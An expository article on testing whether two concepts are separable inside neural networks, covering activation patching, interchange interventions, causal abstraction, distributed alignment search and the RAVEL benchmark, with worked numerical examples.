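# Testing whether two concepts are separable inside a neural network by interchange interventions and activation patching

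## What does it mean to test by intervention whether two concepts are separable?

A neural network that processes text encodes many properties of that text at once, such as its topic, tone, tense, and perhaps whether a statement in it is true. A separability test examines whether the network handles two of these properties independently. The researcher changes the network's internal representation of one property, lets the rest of the computation run, and measures whether the other property changes too. The two are separable if changing either one leaves the other unchanged. This result holds only for the inputs the researcher used, the place in the network where they made the change, and the way they measured its effect.

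Separability matters to engineers who edit a model to write less hostile text, because they need to know whether the edit also makes the model less accurate. It also matters when researchers claim to have found a model's representation of truth, since they need to rule out that they have found its representation of confident tone instead.

Interpretability researchers call such a property a concept. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a reusable unit of information that stays recognisable across contexts. They add that it need not match any category humans have a word for.

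### Activations, directions and probes

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token a vector of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector the network computes at a given layer and token position for a given input.

The most important activations here are those in the residual stream. This view of the transformer comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each layer reads the current vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back, so the vector after any layer is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. What one layer adds remains in the sum unless a later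 layer cancels it, so if we edit the residual stream at layer 8, every layer after that can read the edit.

Single entries of this vector seldom mean anything by themselves. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with the weight matrices, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look for concept directions, which are lines in activation space along which the network is thought to encode a concept. If v is a unit vector along such a line and h is an activation, the dot product v·h gives the strength of the concept in h. The assumption that concepts take this form is called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues consider it a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

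*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) compared several methods for finding a sentiment direction, using short film reviews. One method averages the activations at positive adjectives and subtracts the average at negative adjectives. Another trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a concept from activations, and uses its weights as the direction. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, these two methods gave nearly parallel directions (cosine similarity 99.1%), while a random direction had a similarity of 0.5% with either.

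### Three operations on one prompt

Tigges and colleagues used prompts like "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it. Conclusion: This movie is". Here, this prompt is the base input, whose run the researcher will alter. The source input, which supplies the new value, is the same prompt with "incredible" and "enjoyed" in place of "horrible" and "hated". Without intervention, the model should continue the base with a word like "terrible" and the source with a word like "great".

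The simplest form of activation patching replaces a whole activation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates it with landmarks. The experimenter runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", stores the activation at some site, and substitutes it at the same site while the model runs on "The Colosseum is in". If the model then answers "Paris", the site matters for recalling where a landmark is. In the film example, a flip from "terrible" to "great" would show that the site carries something the model uses to judge the film, but not what that something is, because the patch copies everything in the source activation. If the source text had praised a meal, the patch would have carried over information about food along with the praise.

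An interchange intervention along one direction is narrower. It gives the base activation the source's value along v and leaves the rest alone:

h' = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v

The bracketed term is the difference between the two runs along v. Multiplying it by v gives a change that lies only along v, so every component perpendicular to v keeps its base value.

Two dimensions are enough to see this work. Let the sentiment direction be v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Let the base activation be (2, −4) and the source activation (1, 3). Then v·h_base = 1.2 − 3.2 = −2, a negative sentiment, and v·h_source = 0.6 + 2.4 = 3, a positive one. The difference is 5, so

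h' = (2, −4) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 0).

The new activation has the value 3 along v, the same as the source activation, and the value 4 along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6), the same as the base activation.

The remaining operation, steering, adds v multiplied by a number α that the researcher chooses: h' = h_base + αv. Some researchers instead set a feature to a chosen value, which has nearly the same effect. In this example, α = 5 gives the same result as the interchange. Setting α = 10 moves the activation to (8, 4), so its sentiment value is 8, well above the source's.

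| | Activation | Along v (sentiment) | Perpendicular to v | Along w = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (2, −4) | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| Source, or base after a whole-activation patch | (1, 3) | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Base after interchange along v | (5, 0) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Base after steering with α = 10 | (8, 4) | 8 | 4 | 8 |

The last column shows a second concept, say topic, that a probe decodes along w. The interchange raises its value from 2 to 5, although the source's own value is only 1. This happens only because v and w are not at right angles, so a step of 5 along v also moves the activation 5 × 0.6 = 3 along w.

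Unlike steering, an interchange at least inserts a value taken from a real run. This is an advantage because most conceivable interventions set a model's internals to values that no input ever produces, as Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) observe in *RAVEL*, a benchmark for changing single attributes of cities, people and other entities. Tigges and colleagues also tried steering, adding increasingly negative multiples of the sentiment direction while the model continued a glowing review. The continuations turned negative smoothly and stayed mostly coherent. The researchers were still wary that steering might push activations outside their normal range, and they trusted the result partly because their patching experiments agreed with it.

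### What to measure afterwards

The readout is whatever the researcher measures after the intervention, such as the next word or a longer stretch of generated text. Often it is a difference of logits, the scores a model gives candidate tokens before it picks one. Here it is the score of "great" minus that of "terrible". Tigges and colleagues also counted how often an interchange reversed the predicted sentiment. In the model Pythia-1.4b, at the best layer, exchanging the difference-of-averages direction reversed the prediction for 81.8% of the made-up reviews. Exchanging a direction learned by distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find the direction whose exchange has the intended effect, reversed it for all of them, and exchanging a random direction reversed it for none. On phrases from real reviews, exchanging the same learned direction reversed the prediction in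 only 53.5% of cases, so a good part of the effect depends on the prompts.

Those figures describe the on-target effect, the change in the concept that the researcher set out to change. A separability test also needs the off-target effect, the change in any other concept. For example, *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) shows that ordinary steering from male to female words drifts to a point where the unrelated word "friend" also gains probability.

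A probe can also serve as a readout, but it measures what can be decoded from an activation, and the model may not use that information. The jump from 2 to 5 along w in the table would count as an off-target effect on a probe's score even if no later layer used w. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, therefore place their probes at the model's final layer, where activations are a better guide to the output.

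### Orthogonal, decodable, independent

Three statements about a pair of concepts are easy to confuse: that their directions are orthogonal, that each can be decoded without the other, and that changing one leaves the other unchanged.

Two directions are orthogonal when their dot product is zero. Moving an activation along one then leaves its value along the other unchanged at that site, but later layers can still combine the two in nonlinear ways. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) tested this by taking the steering vector for one behaviour and subtracting its overlap with the direction of a second behaviour, which made the two orthogonal at every layer. Steering with the resulting vector could still bring out the second behaviour. Many researchers also suspect that networks encode more features than an activation has dimensions (the superposition hypothesis), in which case the feature directions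 can at best be nearly orthogonal. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the smallest case, in which three independent concepts share two dimensions and so cannot all be at right angles.

Two concepts are separately decodable if one probe predicts the first concept but is at chance on the second, and another probe does the reverse. We can test this with recorded activations and labels. But *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can reach the same accuracy along different directions, so we can't tell from accuracy which of these directions, if any, the model uses.

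*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) gives an example of this gap. They trained probes on Llama-2-7B to decode the birth year of named people, then applied the interchange formula above. For a person born in the 1920s, for example, they inserted the value that a person born in the 1980s has along the probe's direction and checked whether the model's predicted decade changed. The probe that fitted its data best came from plain regression, but exchanging the value along its direction left an error of 13.7 relative to the source's decade, the same as with no intervention. A probe with a penalty on large weights fitted the data less well, but using its direction cut the error to 7.1. Distributed alignment search reached 6.4.

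Part of this is ordinary overfitting, because the plain probe also did much worse on names outside its training data. But overfitting cannot be the whole explanation. In a small transformer where Emneby and colleagues could compute the right answers exactly, the plain probe decoded held-out data about ten times better than the penalised one but had almost no effect on the output. It had put its weight on directions in which activations hardly vary.

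Activations can also affect a model's output even when the relevant concept is hard to decode from them. In vision models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that patching middle-layer activations changed the predicted count, though probes recovered little about the count from them.

A separability test checks for independence, which neither of the other two properties implies. Mueller and colleagues examined sentiment, domain, voice and tense in two language models. Most of the features they extracted predicted only one of the four concepts, but steering the best feature for one concept often shifted several others.

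Orthogonality is a property of two vectors, and decodability is a property of activations that have already occurred, so neither requires an intervention. Independence does, because it is a claim about what the later layers would do with an activation that differed in one respect and no other. Ordinary text almost never provides that comparison, because when a review turns from hostile to friendly, its words change, and other properties change with them. Barez and colleagues therefore include specificity, along with necessity and sufficiency, among the requirements for a causal claim about a model's parts.

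### What a side effect can mean

Suppose the researcher swaps the sentiment value and the model also rates a factual statement as more likely to be true. At least three things could explain this result.

The two concepts may be entangled in the strict sense, meaning that the network represents them partly in the same place, so any edit to one also changes the other.

The two concepts may also be distinct, with the network computing one from the other. For example, Huang and colleagues note that a city's country determines its continent, but not the reverse. If a patch makes a model treat Paris as a Japanese city and the model then places it in Asia, this side effect is a correct inference from the altered country. Counting it as a failure would penalise the model for being consistent. Such dependence is also asymmetric, so a test in one direction cannot replace a test in the other.

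The intervention may instead have put the network into a state that no input produces. This can happen in the two-dimensional example. The base activation lies 4.47 from the origin and the source 3.16, but the patched activation (5, 0) lies at a distance of 5. If every real input gives an activation within 4.5 of the origin, the patched activation is outside that region, even though both of its coordinates came from real runs. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that when natural activations fill a disc, exchanging one coordinate between two points on its edge can produce a point 1.41 times the radius from the centre. For almost any other shape, enough exchanges will also produce a point outside the natural region. The paper also measures such departures in three common methods. Some are harmless because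 the difference does not affect the later layers. Others can switch on a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs, and a side effect that arises there is weak evidence of how the model normally handles the two concepts.

Any of these cases, or a mixture of them, could produce an off-target effect of the same size, so the size does not distinguish them.

The absence of a side effect can be just as misleading, because the intervention may have done nothing at all. Makelov and colleagues point out that an interchange has no effect unless the base and source differ along the chosen direction and the later layers respond to that direction. The plain regression probe for birth year does not meet both conditions. Anyone who exchanged its direction would find that the model still gave the person's nationality correctly, and might conclude that the two attributes are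 separable, even though the intervention had not changed the birth year. The same mistake is harder to notice when the model stores the concept in a second place, or when backup components take over after the edit.

An unchanged second concept is evidence of separability only if the same experiment shows that the first concept changed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) calls for measuring how the targeted concept responds at several intervention strengths, along with the effects on whatever was supposed to stay the same. It describes a test outside language models that used both measurements to distinguish concepts that could be steered selectively from those that were encoded but entangled and those that the test did not find encoded.

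## What does causal abstraction require before two concepts count as separate variables?

Whether a side effect counts against separability depends on what the researcher expected the intervention to do. In the Paris example, the change of continent is an error only if the researcher assumed country and continent were independent. Causal abstraction is a theory for making such expectations explicit and testing them. The researcher writes down a small causal model of the task, states which part of the network corresponds to each variable, and checks whether the same exchange has the same effect in the network and the small model. Two concepts count as separate variables if the small model has a variable for each, the two variables correspond to separate parts of the network, and the small model's predictions hold.

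### The high-level model and the alignment

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the general theory. It defines a causal model as a set of variables, a range of values for each, and a rule that computes each variable from others. A neural network fits this definition, with neurons as variables and weights that supply the rules. The paper calls the network the low-level model. The high-level model has a handful of variables whose values a person can interpret.

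The main example is a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is True if the shapes match within both pairs or within neither. The obvious algorithm computes a variable Y1 for whether the first two shapes match and a variable Y2 for whether the last two match, then checks whether Y1 and Y2 agree.

An alignment assigns each high-level variable a group of neurons and a rule that translates the group's activations into a value of the variable. No neuron belongs to two groups, and the leftover neurons correspond to no high-level variable. The high-level model is an abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating first and then making the matching intervention on the high-level model.

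In the base input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, the first pair matches and the second does not, so the algorithm answers False. In the source input square, triangle, triangle, triangle, the first pair does not match. If we give Y1 its source value, neither pair counts as matching and the algorithm answers True. The network must also answer True when we copy the activations of the Y1 neurons from the source run. Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand so that it passes every such test. With three possible shapes in each of four positions, there are 81 inputs. This gives 6,561 pairs of base and source inputs when we exchange one variable, and 531,441 combinations when Y1 and Y2 come from two different sources.

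Trained networks rarely divide this neatly, because the directions for different concepts usually involve many of the same neurons. The theory therefore allows a reversible change of coordinates before the coordinates are divided into groups. In one example, two neurons hold two bits of information in a coordinate system tilted by 20 degrees. Each neuron mixes both bits, but undoing the tilt gives each bit its own coordinate. Separate variables must therefore occupy separate parts of the new coordinate system, and whether two concepts count as separate depends heavily on which changes of coordinates we permit.

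### Three rival models of truth and sentiment

Suppose a language model reads a short statement, then answers whether it is true and whether its tone is positive. Each statement combines a right or wrong claim with warm or cold wording, as in "Happily, Rome is in Italy" or "Sadly, Rome is in Spain". Let c = 1 if the claim is right and 0 otherwise, and let w = 1 if the wording is warm and 0 otherwise. At least three causal models could describe how the language model gets from the statement to its answers.

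- **Model A, two independent variables:** T = c and S = w. The network answers the first question from T and the second from S.
- **Model B, sentiment computed partly from truth:** T = c and S = w × T. A statement counts as positive only if it is both warm and true.
- **Model C, one shared variable:** U = (c, w). The network answers both questions from U, and no exchange can replace only half of it.

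Let the base be "Happily, Rome is in Italy" and the source "Sadly, Rome is in Spain". The models predict these answers:

| What the researcher exchanges | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | true, positive | true, positive | true, positive |
| Truth only | false, positive | false, negative | false, negative |
| Sentiment only | true, negative | true, negative | false, negative |
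| Both | false, negative | false, negative | false, negative |

In Model C, truth cannot be exchanged on its own. The model's entries show what happens when the researcher exchanges a part of the network that they think carries truth but that actually carries U.

Exchanging truth distinguishes Model A from the other two, and exchanging sentiment distinguishes Model C from the other two. A researcher who runs only the first experiment and sees sentiment change can't tell whether the network matches Model B or Model C. The intervention in the last row doesn't distinguish any of the models, but it is still worth running to check that the chosen site carries both concepts.

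Models B and C differ in how the side effect arises, as well as in its direction. Suppose the base is "Happily, Rome is in Spain" and the source is "Sadly, Rome is in Italy". Under Model B, both have negative sentiment, the first because it is false and the second because it is cold. If we exchange truth alone, the base becomes warm and true, so its sentiment turns positive. The source's sentiment was negative, so the later layers must have computed the positive sentiment from the new truth value and the base's own wording. Model C instead predicts a negative sentiment, copied from the source along with the truth value. Two concepts can still be separate variables if one has a one-way effect on the other, as in Model B, but not if they are entangled.

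Without any intervention, we can run the network on a warm falsehood, which Model A labels positive and Model B labels negative. But a negative output would not establish Model B, because the network might evaluate the claim twice, once to compute T and again to compute sentiment (S = w × c). Such a network gives the same output as Model B on every ordinary statement. The two differ only when we exchange T, which can change the sentiment in Model B but not in this network.

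Models A and C also agree on every ordinary statement. Geiger and colleagues permit simplifying a model by merging two variables into one, so any network that fits Model A also fits a model with the single variable U. Model C competes with Model A only because it also claims that U cannot be divided. One working alignment for Model A refutes that claim, but a failed search doesn't prove it, because some other alignment might have worked. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced distributed alignment search, found a perfect alignment for a single variable recording whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "animal", but the part of the network that held this variable could be divided further, into parts for the identity of the words.

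### What interchange intervention accuracy measures

Large trained networks rarely match a simple high-level model on every exchange, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of tested exchanges after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. If the base and the source are the same input, the exchange changes nothing, and IIA is the network's ordinary accuracy.

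Even a tiny network can answer every input correctly and still disagree with the high-level model under interchange interventions. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes one that takes two true-or-false inputs and answers all four cases correctly. The high-level model has two intermediate variables, and there are 16 ordered pairs of base and source inputs, which makes 32 interventions. The network disagrees with the model on six of them, so its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 81.25%. Training the network on such interventions, as the paper proposes, raises its IIA to 100% without changing its ordinary answers.

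An IIA below 100% shows that this high-level model, under this alignment, is not an exact description of the network, but it does not show why. The causal model may be false, or the researcher may have picked the wrong layer, made a group too small, or stopped searching for an alignment too early. The network may also follow one causal model on some inputs and another on the rest. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) addresses this possibility by using the input to determine which of several models applies.

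A score also means little without the list of pairs used to compute it. Suppose a network follows Model C and the researcher tests Model A by exchanging truth. The exchange also transfers the source's tone, so the network departs from Model A's prediction only when base and source differ in tone. IIA is therefore 50% if half the pairs differ in tone and 90% if a tenth do, although the two concepts are equally inseparable in both cases. If the researcher scores only the answer to the truth question, IIA is 100%. To test separability, the researcher needs to include the concept that should stay the same in the predicted output, and should report the score for pairs that differ in that concept.

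In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a score of 1 for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and in the algorithm. Even then, other algorithms may also fit the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that there may also be several working alignments between a given network and algorithm. So when someone reports finding "the" truth variable, another part of the network may have served equally well.

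### How distributed alignment search works

Nobody can try every change of coordinates by hand, so distributed alignment search (DAS) learns one by gradient descent. The researcher first fixes the high-level model, the layer and token position, and the number of coordinates for each variable. DAS then learns a square matrix W while the network's weights stay frozen.

For an activation h, the matrix gives new coordinates z = Wh. In standard DAS, W is orthogonal, which means that its rows have length one and stand at right angles to each other. Multiplying by W then rotates or reflects the activation without stretching it, and the transpose of W undoes the operation. The entries of z fall into consecutive blocks:

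z = (z_truth, z_sentiment, z_extra)

The last block holds whatever the causal model has no variable for. Grant and colleagues describe it as containing activity that does not affect the behaviour under study.

To exchange truth, the researcher runs the network on the base and on the source, computes z for both, and builds a new vector:

z' = (z_truth from the source, z_sentiment from the base, z_extra from the base)

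The inverse map turns z' back into an activation, h' = W⁻¹z', and the base run continues from h'. When a block has only one coordinate, this is the single-direction interchange from the film-review example, with that direction as a row of W. DAS adds a way to find the directions.

For that it needs a target, and the high-level model supplies one. If the base is "Happily, Rome is in Italy", the source is "Sadly, Rome is in Spain", and the exchange concerns truth alone, Model A's answers are "false" and "positive". No real statement in the experiment has to carry this label. It says what the answers would be if only the truth value had been different. The loss is the cross-entropy between the network's output and this counterfactual label:

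L = −log p(label | base run continued from h')

If the network gives the label a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; at a probability of 0.1, it is about 2.3. The training program averages the loss over many pairs and over exchanges of truth, of sentiment and of both. It passes the gradient back through the frozen layers and adjusts W. The researcher then computes IIA on pairs not used in training.

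Because the labels come from Model A, DAS is optimized to find a division into truth and sentiment. To compare Model A with Model B, the researcher has to train a second matrix on Model B's labels, at the same site and with the same block sizes, and compare the two matrices on exchanges where the two models' labels differ. The labels must also cover both truth and sentiment, because a loss based only on truth labels does not keep sentiment out of the truth block. A multi-task version of DAS adds this constraint.

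Block size also has to be chosen, because a block that is too small cannot hold the variable and a large one can hold other concepts too. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) trains a separate rotation for each candidate size and keeps the best. Boundless DAS, the method of *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the sizes together with W. It replaces the fixed blocks with adjustable masks, which at first mix base and source values near the edge of a block and become sharp during training. This avoids the separate runs, which would take considerable compute in a model as large as Alpaca, the language model on which the paper used the method. The map is still a rotation, so Boundless DAS still assumes that each variable occupies a flat subspace.

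Using an orthogonal matrix also assumes that the subspaces for truth and sentiment are perpendicular. If the network's directions for the two concepts aren't perpendicular, no rotation can give each direction its own block. Some researchers therefore allow any invertible matrix.

### Can a flexible enough map align anything with anything?

Geiger and colleagues would prefer to allow any reversible map, including nonlinear ones, rather than only rotations, and to treat each proposed division of a network into features as a hypothesis that experiments can refute. But with no limit on the map, experiments can refute very little. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves the task, for all exchanges that use values from real inputs.

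Such a map works like a lookup table. It gives every statement a unique code in each block of z, so combining the truth code of one statement with the remaining codes of another produces a combination that belongs to no statement. Real activations don't constrain where the inverse map sends this combination, so it can go to any activation that makes the network produce the answer the algorithm requires.

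This construction depends on five assumptions. The network must give different inputs different activations at every layer, or the codes would not be unique. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random initial weights almost surely meet this condition, if we ignore rounding. For every possible output, each layer must have some activation that leads to it. This can fail in theory, because the final layer of a language model may be too narrow for every word to be the top prediction, but in practice it seems to hold. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as the set of all texts is. The network must have enough parts, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables. Finally, the network must already solve the task, because when the same statement serves as both base and source, the exchange changes nothing and no map can correct a wrong answer.

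Models A and C give the same answers to every ordinary statement. So if the map is unrestricted, a network with a single indivisible variable for truth and sentiment would reach an IIA of 100% for Model A. We would then learn nothing about the network from finding that two concepts are separate variables.

The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that gradient descent will find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained some maps. In a small network for hierarchical equality, rotations gave a much lower IIA at the third layer than at the earlier ones, which might suggest where the network holds Y1 and Y2. With a nonlinear map, this pattern disappeared and IIA was close to perfect at every layer. The most complex map exceeded 80% IIA on a network with random weights. However, for an algorithm that copies the first object into a variable, IIA stayed near 50% under every map, probably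 because the nonlinear map was still too small.

A later experiment used Pythia language models of four sizes and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The high-level variable records the order in which the names appear. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned this task. Yet nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm with all four sizes, and did so perfectly when the models had random weights and could not do the task.

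### Linear maps, new words and a problem from 2026

One reply is to allow only linear maps. A rotation applies the same matrix to every pair of codes, so it cannot send each new combination to a separately chosen destination. The Pythia results give this some support. In the 410-million-parameter model, which began to learn the task around training step 3,000, an eight-layer nonlinear map reached near-perfect IIA at every stage of training. The IIA of linear maps stayed much closer to the model's performance and approached 100% only at the end of training.

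Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively appealing but say they cannot give a formal argument for it. In some cases a linear map also scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation can learn part of the task. They recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to think the network encodes the features linearly. Otherwise the researcher has to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do this. Research on probes has never resolved the same problem.

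Restricting the search to linear maps can make separable concepts look entangled. A network might represent truth and sentiment separately, but in a form that no rotation can isolate, and linear DAS would then fail on Model A. A failed linear search therefore supports only the conclusion that no linear division was found at that site, for those block sizes.

The other reply is to test the map on new inputs, since a lookup table fails on entries it does not contain. The nonlinear maps in the main Pythia experiments did well on prompts outside their training data, but when Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low. A random split of the prompts is therefore not enough. For the statements about Rome, the test set should have other cities and other adverbs, not just new pairings of the old ones. It also makes sense to repeat the whole search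 on an untrained copy of the network, because a high score there can only come from the map.

Even with these precautions, a linear map can connect two directions that the network never connects, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. Their thought experiment starts with a language model that chooses "is" or "are" depending on whether the subject is singular or plural. They add a neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine, and give it no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything.

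Suppose the relevant part of the activation is (gender, number), with −1 for masculine or singular and +1 for feminine or plural. One invertible map gives the new coordinates z = (gender, number − gender). "The man next to the counter" has the activation (−1, −1), so z = (−1, 0). "The woman next to the counter" has the activation (1, −1), so z = (1, −2). Replacing the first coordinate of the first sentence's z with that of the second gives z' = (1, 0), which maps back to the activation (1, 1). The number is now plural, so the model continues with "are". The verb's number appears to depend on the subject's gender only because of the map. The first coordinate depends only on gender, but changing it while holding number − gender fixed also changes number.

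An orthogonal matrix reads and writes each coordinate along the same direction, which rules out this map. But a rotation can produce a similar effect by using a direction halfway between gender and number, provided the unused gender signal is strong enough. The 2026 paper also finds parasite features in trained models, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, in both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. It concludes that agreement under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful feature.

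This mistake could happen with the network that checks a claim twice. That network computes truth and sentiment separately, but it answers ordinary statements as Model B would. A search trained on Model B's labels could learn a map that reads the truth value and writes to sentiment. The map's IIA would be high, and the researcher would wrongly report that the network computes sentiment from truth.

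## Can one attribute of an entity be changed without changing its others?

Facts about familiar entities suit a separability test because the answers are easy to check. A researcher can prompt a language model for the country, continent and language of Paris, change its internal representation of one of these attributes, and prompt it again. Huang and colleagues built the benchmark RAVEL (Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models) on this idea in 2024. They used it to compare how well different methods isolate concepts, which nobody had done before. Their scores are for Llama2-7B, a model from 2023, and are now out of date. But researchers still use the design and the metric, so the weaknesses of both also affect newer results.

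### How RAVEL measures separation

For example, the base input could be "Paris is in the continent of" and the source input "Tokyo is a large city". The researcher uses the method under test to select a part of the activation that may encode the continent, then replaces its value with the one from the Tokyo run. The model's answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". The same replacement on "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". If the answer becomes "Japanese", the replacement has changed the language as well.

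RAVEL covers five types of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each type has four to six attributes, for a total of 23. A city has a country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone, and a verb has a definition, past tense, pronunciation and third-person singular. We can't study how a model stores a fact it can't recall, so Huang and colleagues kept only entities and prompts on which Llama2-7B was right about 95% of the time. This left 2,800 entities. They made every exchange in the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name.

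The benchmark splits its data in two ways. In the entity split, a method is trained on half of the entities and tested on the other half, with the same prompt templates. In the context split, it is tested on the same entities with new templates. The entity split guards better against a map that works like a lookup table for the training entities.

For an attribute A and the feature that a method proposes for it, the scores are:

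Cause(A) = share of exchanges after which a prompt about A gets the source's value

Iso(A) = share of exchanges after which a prompt about another attribute keeps the base's value, averaged over all the other attributes

Disentangle(A) = ½ [Cause(A) + Iso(A)]

The score for an entity type is the mean Disentangle score across its attributes, and the overall score is the mean across the five entity types.

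### Adding an isolation loss to DAS

In its plain form on RAVEL, DAS trains only on prompts about the target attribute, so nothing in its loss stops a continent subspace from changing the language too. Multi-task DAS, which Huang and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, adds a second kind of training example. After the same exchange, the model reads a prompt about another attribute B, and the label is the base's own value:

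L_Iso(B) = −log p(base's value of B | base run after the exchange)

The total loss is the Cause loss plus the average of the isolation losses:

L = L_Cause(A) + (1/m) Σ L_Iso(B)

Here m is the number of other attributes, so the isolation terms have the same total weight as the Cause term. For the Paris and Tokyo pair, the Cause term favours "Asia" on the continent prompt, and the isolation terms favour "France", "French" and so on.

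The comparison also included sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a combination of a few entries, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. It learns this dictionary without labels, so a researcher still has to find out which latents go with which attribute. These were the Disentangle scores on Llama2-7B, in percent:

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
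| Whole-activation patch | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

### What the average can hide

An intervention that does nothing would get a Disentangle score of about 48. The unaltered model answers about 95% of the prompts correctly, so Iso would be about 95 and Cause close to 0. The sparse autoencoder's 48.6 on new entities is hardly better.

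Opposite failures can also produce similar averages. On the past tense of verbs outside the training data, plain DAS had a Cause of 92.0 and an Iso of 11.9, for an average of 52. Multi-task DAS had a Cause of 1.2 and an Iso of 88.4, for an average of about 45. Plain DAS exchanged nearly everything about the verb and multi-task DAS exchanged almost nothing, so neither isolated the past tense. The past tense is unusually hard on the entity split because each verb has its own form, and the forms in the test never appear as training labels.

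Iso is an average over an entity's other attributes, five in the case of a city, so it can hide a failure on one pair. Suppose that exchanging the country always changed the language too but affected nothing else. Iso would fall by 20 points and Disentangle by only 10, so a method could score 90 on Disentangle without separating country from language at all. To judge whether two particular attributes are separable, we need the result for that pair.

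### Larger subspaces change more and isolate less

Huang and colleagues also varied the size of the exchanged feature, from about 1% to about 50% of the available dimensions. Larger features generally raised Cause and lowered Iso. This is expected, since each added direction copies more from the source, and exchanging all of them amounts to a whole-activation patch. But even that patch often failed to change the target. Its Cause and Iso scores averaged 40.5, so they sum to 81, and Cause was at most 81. One possible reason is that the other tokens of a name also carry information about the entity.

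The isolation loss moves a method along the same trade-off. On new cities, plain DAS scored 73.0 on control (Cause) and 51.3 on isolation (Iso), while multi-task DAS scored 57.1 and 89.8. The average rose by 11 points because isolation improved more than control declined.

For most attributes, the DAS methods did best with 512 or 2,048 of Llama2-7B's 4,096 dimensions. If all six city attributes took 2,048 dimensions each, their subspaces would have to overlap. RAVEL permits this because each attribute's subspace is trained separately. A high score is therefore a weaker result than an alignment in the sense of causal abstraction, which gives every variable its own part of the activation at the same time.

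### Which city attributes resisted separation

With plain DAS, exchanging the feature for any city attribute also tended to change the continent and the time zone. For example, exchanging the continent changed the time zone in 62% of cases. This happens partly because most time zones in the data begin with the name of a continent, as in "Asia/Shanghai", so the answers to the two questions often start the same way. Multi-task DAS removed most of these side effects.

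It could not separate country from language, or latitude from longitude, but it did separate language from continent. The same pairs were hard for all five supervised methods in the comparison: an adversarial probe, a learned mask over neurons, DAS, and multi-task versions of the last two. This suggests that the difficulty lies in Llama2-7B's representations rather than in any one training objective. The evidence isn't conclusive, because all five methods look for neurons or linear subspaces at the same token and might miss the same things.

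Correlation in the training text could explain the link between country and language. It explains the link between latitude and longitude poorly, because Huang and colleagues describe these as the least correlated of the pairs they discuss. Latitude and longitude are both given as numbers over a similar range, so the model may store them in a common format that a linear exchange can't separate.

How separable the attributes appear also depends on the layer tested. For the country feature that multi-task DAS found, Iso on new cities rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, where the Disentangle score peaked. Features from the earliest layers did not generalize to new cities. Testing only layer 8 would therefore have shown much more entanglement than testing layer 16 of the same model.

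### When one attribute determines another

RAVEL's isolation score does not account for the fact that a city's country determines its continent. If an intervention changes Paris's country to Japan, a perfect score requires the model to still place Paris in Europe, though no city could be in both. It also requires Paris to keep its longitude, which no place in Japan shares. Paris could coherently keep its language, since a French-speaking city in Japan is unusual but possible.

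When the model answers "Asia", it may have inferred the continent from the new country, or the exchange may have copied both country and continent from a shared representation. A well-chosen source could distinguish these explanations in the example of truth and sentiment, but not here, because any source city in Japan is also in Asia.

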